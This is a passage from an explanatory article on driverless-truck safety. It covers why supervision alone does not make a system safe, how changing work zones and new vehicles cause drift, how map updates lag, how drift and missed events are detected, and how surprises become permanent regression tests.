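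An operator was in the driver's seat in all of those crashes, so supervision does not make an incompetent system safe. It is likely to work less well in a truck at 65 mph, where the operator has less room to correct a mistake. All of the failures could happen on an interstate, and a trailer makes a bad lane change more dangerous.

The case also shows the value of compulsory crash reports, which prompted NHTSA to investigate. A truck fleet may never have 16 similar minor crashes that reveal a pattern, because its first collision with a stopped car could be fatal. Its developer has to look for the pattern in cases where a truck detected an object late or left little room around it.

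### When the road changes and the software does not

A truck can become less safe even if its software doesn't change, which engineers call drift. Suppose a truck mishandles 1 in 1,000 work zones with familiar layouts and 3 in 100 with unfamiliar ones. If 2% of layouts are unfamiliar at launch, it mishandles about 1.6 of every 1,000 work zones. If contractors adopt a new type of barrier and the share of unfamiliar layouts rises to 12%, it mishandles about 4.5. The failure rate has nearly tripled, although the software would still get the same score on its original tests.

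New vehicles, including driverless trucks, have a similar effect. Since the October 2026 exemption, a truck on the shoulder may have flashing beacons on its cab and no warning triangles behind it, which was rare when developers recorded most of their training data. Other drivers may also change their behaviour. If they learn that driverless trucks always leave a gap, more of them may cut in.

Maps go out of date faster than models. When one of Aurora's trucks finds a lane unexpectedly closed, the company updates its map and shares the change with the other trucks. If trucks pass ten minutes apart and an update takes half an hour, two or three more will arrive with the old map, so each must be able to handle the closure using its own sensors.

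Engineers can monitor the inputs as well as the truck's behaviour to detect drift. Signs of drift include more objects that fit no known class, more mismatches between the map and the road, and more requests for remote assistance. A rise in any of them may come months before a crash.

Events that the software misses are harder to find once the cab is empty. On supervised trips, operators can flag them. A driverless truck can flag only what its own checks detect, and those checks may miss the same object that perception missed. By the end of April 2026, about 7% of Aurora's 5.3 million commercial miles had been driverless, so someone was still on board to notice problems for most of them. As the driverless share grows, the company will need other ways to find missed events, such as searching the recordings with slower, more powerful software and collecting reports from police, road crews and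 other drivers.

Each surprise should then become a permanent test. Suppose a truck reacts late to a new type of barrier. Engineers find out whether the map, perception or the planner caused the delay and build tests from the event, as they do for the perception regression suite. They first run the old software on these tests. If it passes, the tests do not reproduce the fault and cannot show that an update has fixed it. Tests that the old software fails join the regression gate for every later release. If the event contradicts a claim in the safety case, such as that trucks will recognise any barrier in the lane, the company has to reopen that claim and may have to keep its trucks away from work zones that use the new barrier until an update passes the tests.
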